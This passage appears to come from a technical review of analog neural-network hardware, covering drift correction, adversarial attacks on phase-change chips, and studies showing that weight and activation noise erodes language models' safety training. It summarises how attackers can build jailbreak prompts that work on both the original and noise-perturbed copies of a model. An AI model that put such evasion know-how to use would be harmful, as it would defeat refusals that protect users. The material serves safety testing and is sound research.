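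The researchers treated the average drift and the random differences between cells separately. A small change in the read voltage multiplies a cell's current, so adjusting this voltage can cancel most of the average drift. For the random differences, they recalculated the batch normalization. The accuracies were:

| Days | 10 classes, recalculation only | 10 classes, both corrections | 100 classes, recalculation only | 100 classes, both corrections |
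|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91.3% | 92.5% | 77.4% | 80.3% |
| 30 | 86.9% | 92.2% | 70.8% | 79.6% |
| 60 | 59.6% | 91.4% | 45.9% | 78.3% |

The software versions reached 93.7% and 82.1% accuracy, so with both corrections the networks were within 2.3 and 3.8 percentage points of the software versions after 60 days. These accuracies come from simulations based on the measured drift, with 500 runs per case, not from networks running on the chip. Accuracy was still falling between day 30 and day 60, so these results aren't enough to predict how the cells would perform after a year.

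The recalculation can compensate for the random differences, as Brazzini and colleagues say it does, but only in part. It restores the average and the size of each output but leaves errors that vary from input to input, which probably account for much of the remaining loss.

### Deliberate attacks

An attacker can alter an input so that a network gets it wrong, often with changes too small for a person to notice. Hardware noise might protect against such adversarial inputs, because the attacker can't predict exactly what the chip will compute.

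Lammie and colleagues tested this on a real phase-change chip with a CIFAR-10 classifier. They measured the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified images that an attack turns into errors. For all three types of attack, the rate was highest for the original software network, lower after noise-aware training, lower still on 4-bit digital hardware, and lowest on the analog chip.

This comparison favors the chip, because the researchers prepared the attacks on it with a simulation but used the other systems themselves to prepare the attacks on those. When they gave the attacker full access to the chip, attacks succeeded more often, but still less often than on digital hardware. They also point out that attack inputs made for one chip are specific to that chip, which makes large-scale attacks harder.

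In simulations where the two kinds of noise reduced accuracy equally, noise of a fixed size at the outputs protected the network better than noise in the weights, whose effect depends on the input. Errors fixed during programming protected it just as well as noise that changed during use.

The noise that protects the classifier from attacks also makes it less accurate. It got 84.3% of the images right on the chip, about 4 points fewer than in software. The attack success rate doesn't reflect this loss, because it leaves out images that the classifier already got wrong because of the noise. If an attack succeeded on 30% of the images each system had classified correctly, the chip would get 59% of all images right and the software network 62%.

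An attacker who allows for the noise can also undo part of the protection. Fixed errors protect a chip only as long as the attacker can't measure them, and attackers, like designers, can reduce changing noise by averaging over repeated runs. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Navigating the Safety Landscape* that small random changes to a language model's weights made prompts designed to get around its safety training much less successful. But they warn that attackers can create stronger prompts that target both the original model and several altered versions of it. Lammie and colleagues also expect the protection to shrink as analog hardware becomes more precise.

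Noise also gives less protection against repeated attacks. If it lowers an attack's success rate to 20% per attempt, an attacker still has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. A robustness test should therefore assume an attacker who knows about the noise and can try many times.

### Noise and safety training

Safety training teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests. Noise can weaken it even when nobody attacks the model. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, disturbed Llama-3-8B-Instruct in software and counted its harmful replies with two automatic judges. They also measured its average accuracy on 11 general tasks:

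| Disturbance | Harmful replies, HarmBench judge | Harmful replies, Llama Guard judge | General accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7% | 8.3% | 67.8% |
| Weights rounded to 4 bits | 21.0% | 18.3% | 65.3% |
| Strongest noise on the weights | 16.7% | 22.3% | 59.9% |
| 8% noise on the activations | 20.3% | 19.3% | 60.6% |
| 10% noise on the activations | 25.7% | 37.3% | 56.9% |

Rounding the weights to 4 bits doubled the share of harmful replies but lowered general accuracy by only 2.5 points, so a test of accuracy alone would miss most of the damage. When noise in the activations, the values that pass between layers, exceeded 10% of their standard deviation, the share of replies that Llama Guard judged harmful rose to 62.7%, while HarmBench's share fell slightly. This may be because the judges treat garbled replies differently.

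At 10% noise, a short round of extra safety training lowered the share of responses flagged by the HarmBench judge from 25.7% to 21.1%. Liu and colleagues then refined the most sensitive layers by measuring the loss at randomly disturbed weights, which resembles noise-aware training. This lowered the share only slightly more, to 19.9%.

Peng and colleagues found that small random changes to the weights of four open models left their refusals intact. Beyond a certain size of change, safety collapsed almost at once, while general ability declined gradually. They call the safe region a safety basin. Its width varies between models and can change with training. On Qwen 2.5 7B, the repair method in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) made the basin wider and deeper than the other methods tested did.

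Peng and colleagues scaled their random changes to the size of each layer's weights, which amounts to adding Gaussian noise in proportion to the typical weight. All the models had broken down completely by the time the noise exceeded half the typical weight. The unmodified model on a resistive array, described earlier, had an error of two-thirds of the typical weight, which would put it outside the basin. Reducing the largest weight to 0.4 cut the error to about a quarter of the typical weight, which could be inside or outside the basin, depending on the model. Near a basin's steep edge, two copies of a model could behave very differently even if their errors were similar, so testing one copy isn't enough.

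All these disturbances came from software. *Activation Approximations Can Incur Safety Vulnerabilities in Aligned LLMs*, by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, also used software disturbances, but they came from simplified calculations inside the model, not analog noise. Büchel and colleagues, who found a drop in refusals in Phi-3-mini, came closer to real hardware because they based their simulated errors on measurements from a phase-change chip. None of these studies ran a safety-trained language model on a physical analog chip. Until someone does, developers can add a fixed set of harmful prompts to the test plan and run it on every programmed copy, and again after each correction for drift.
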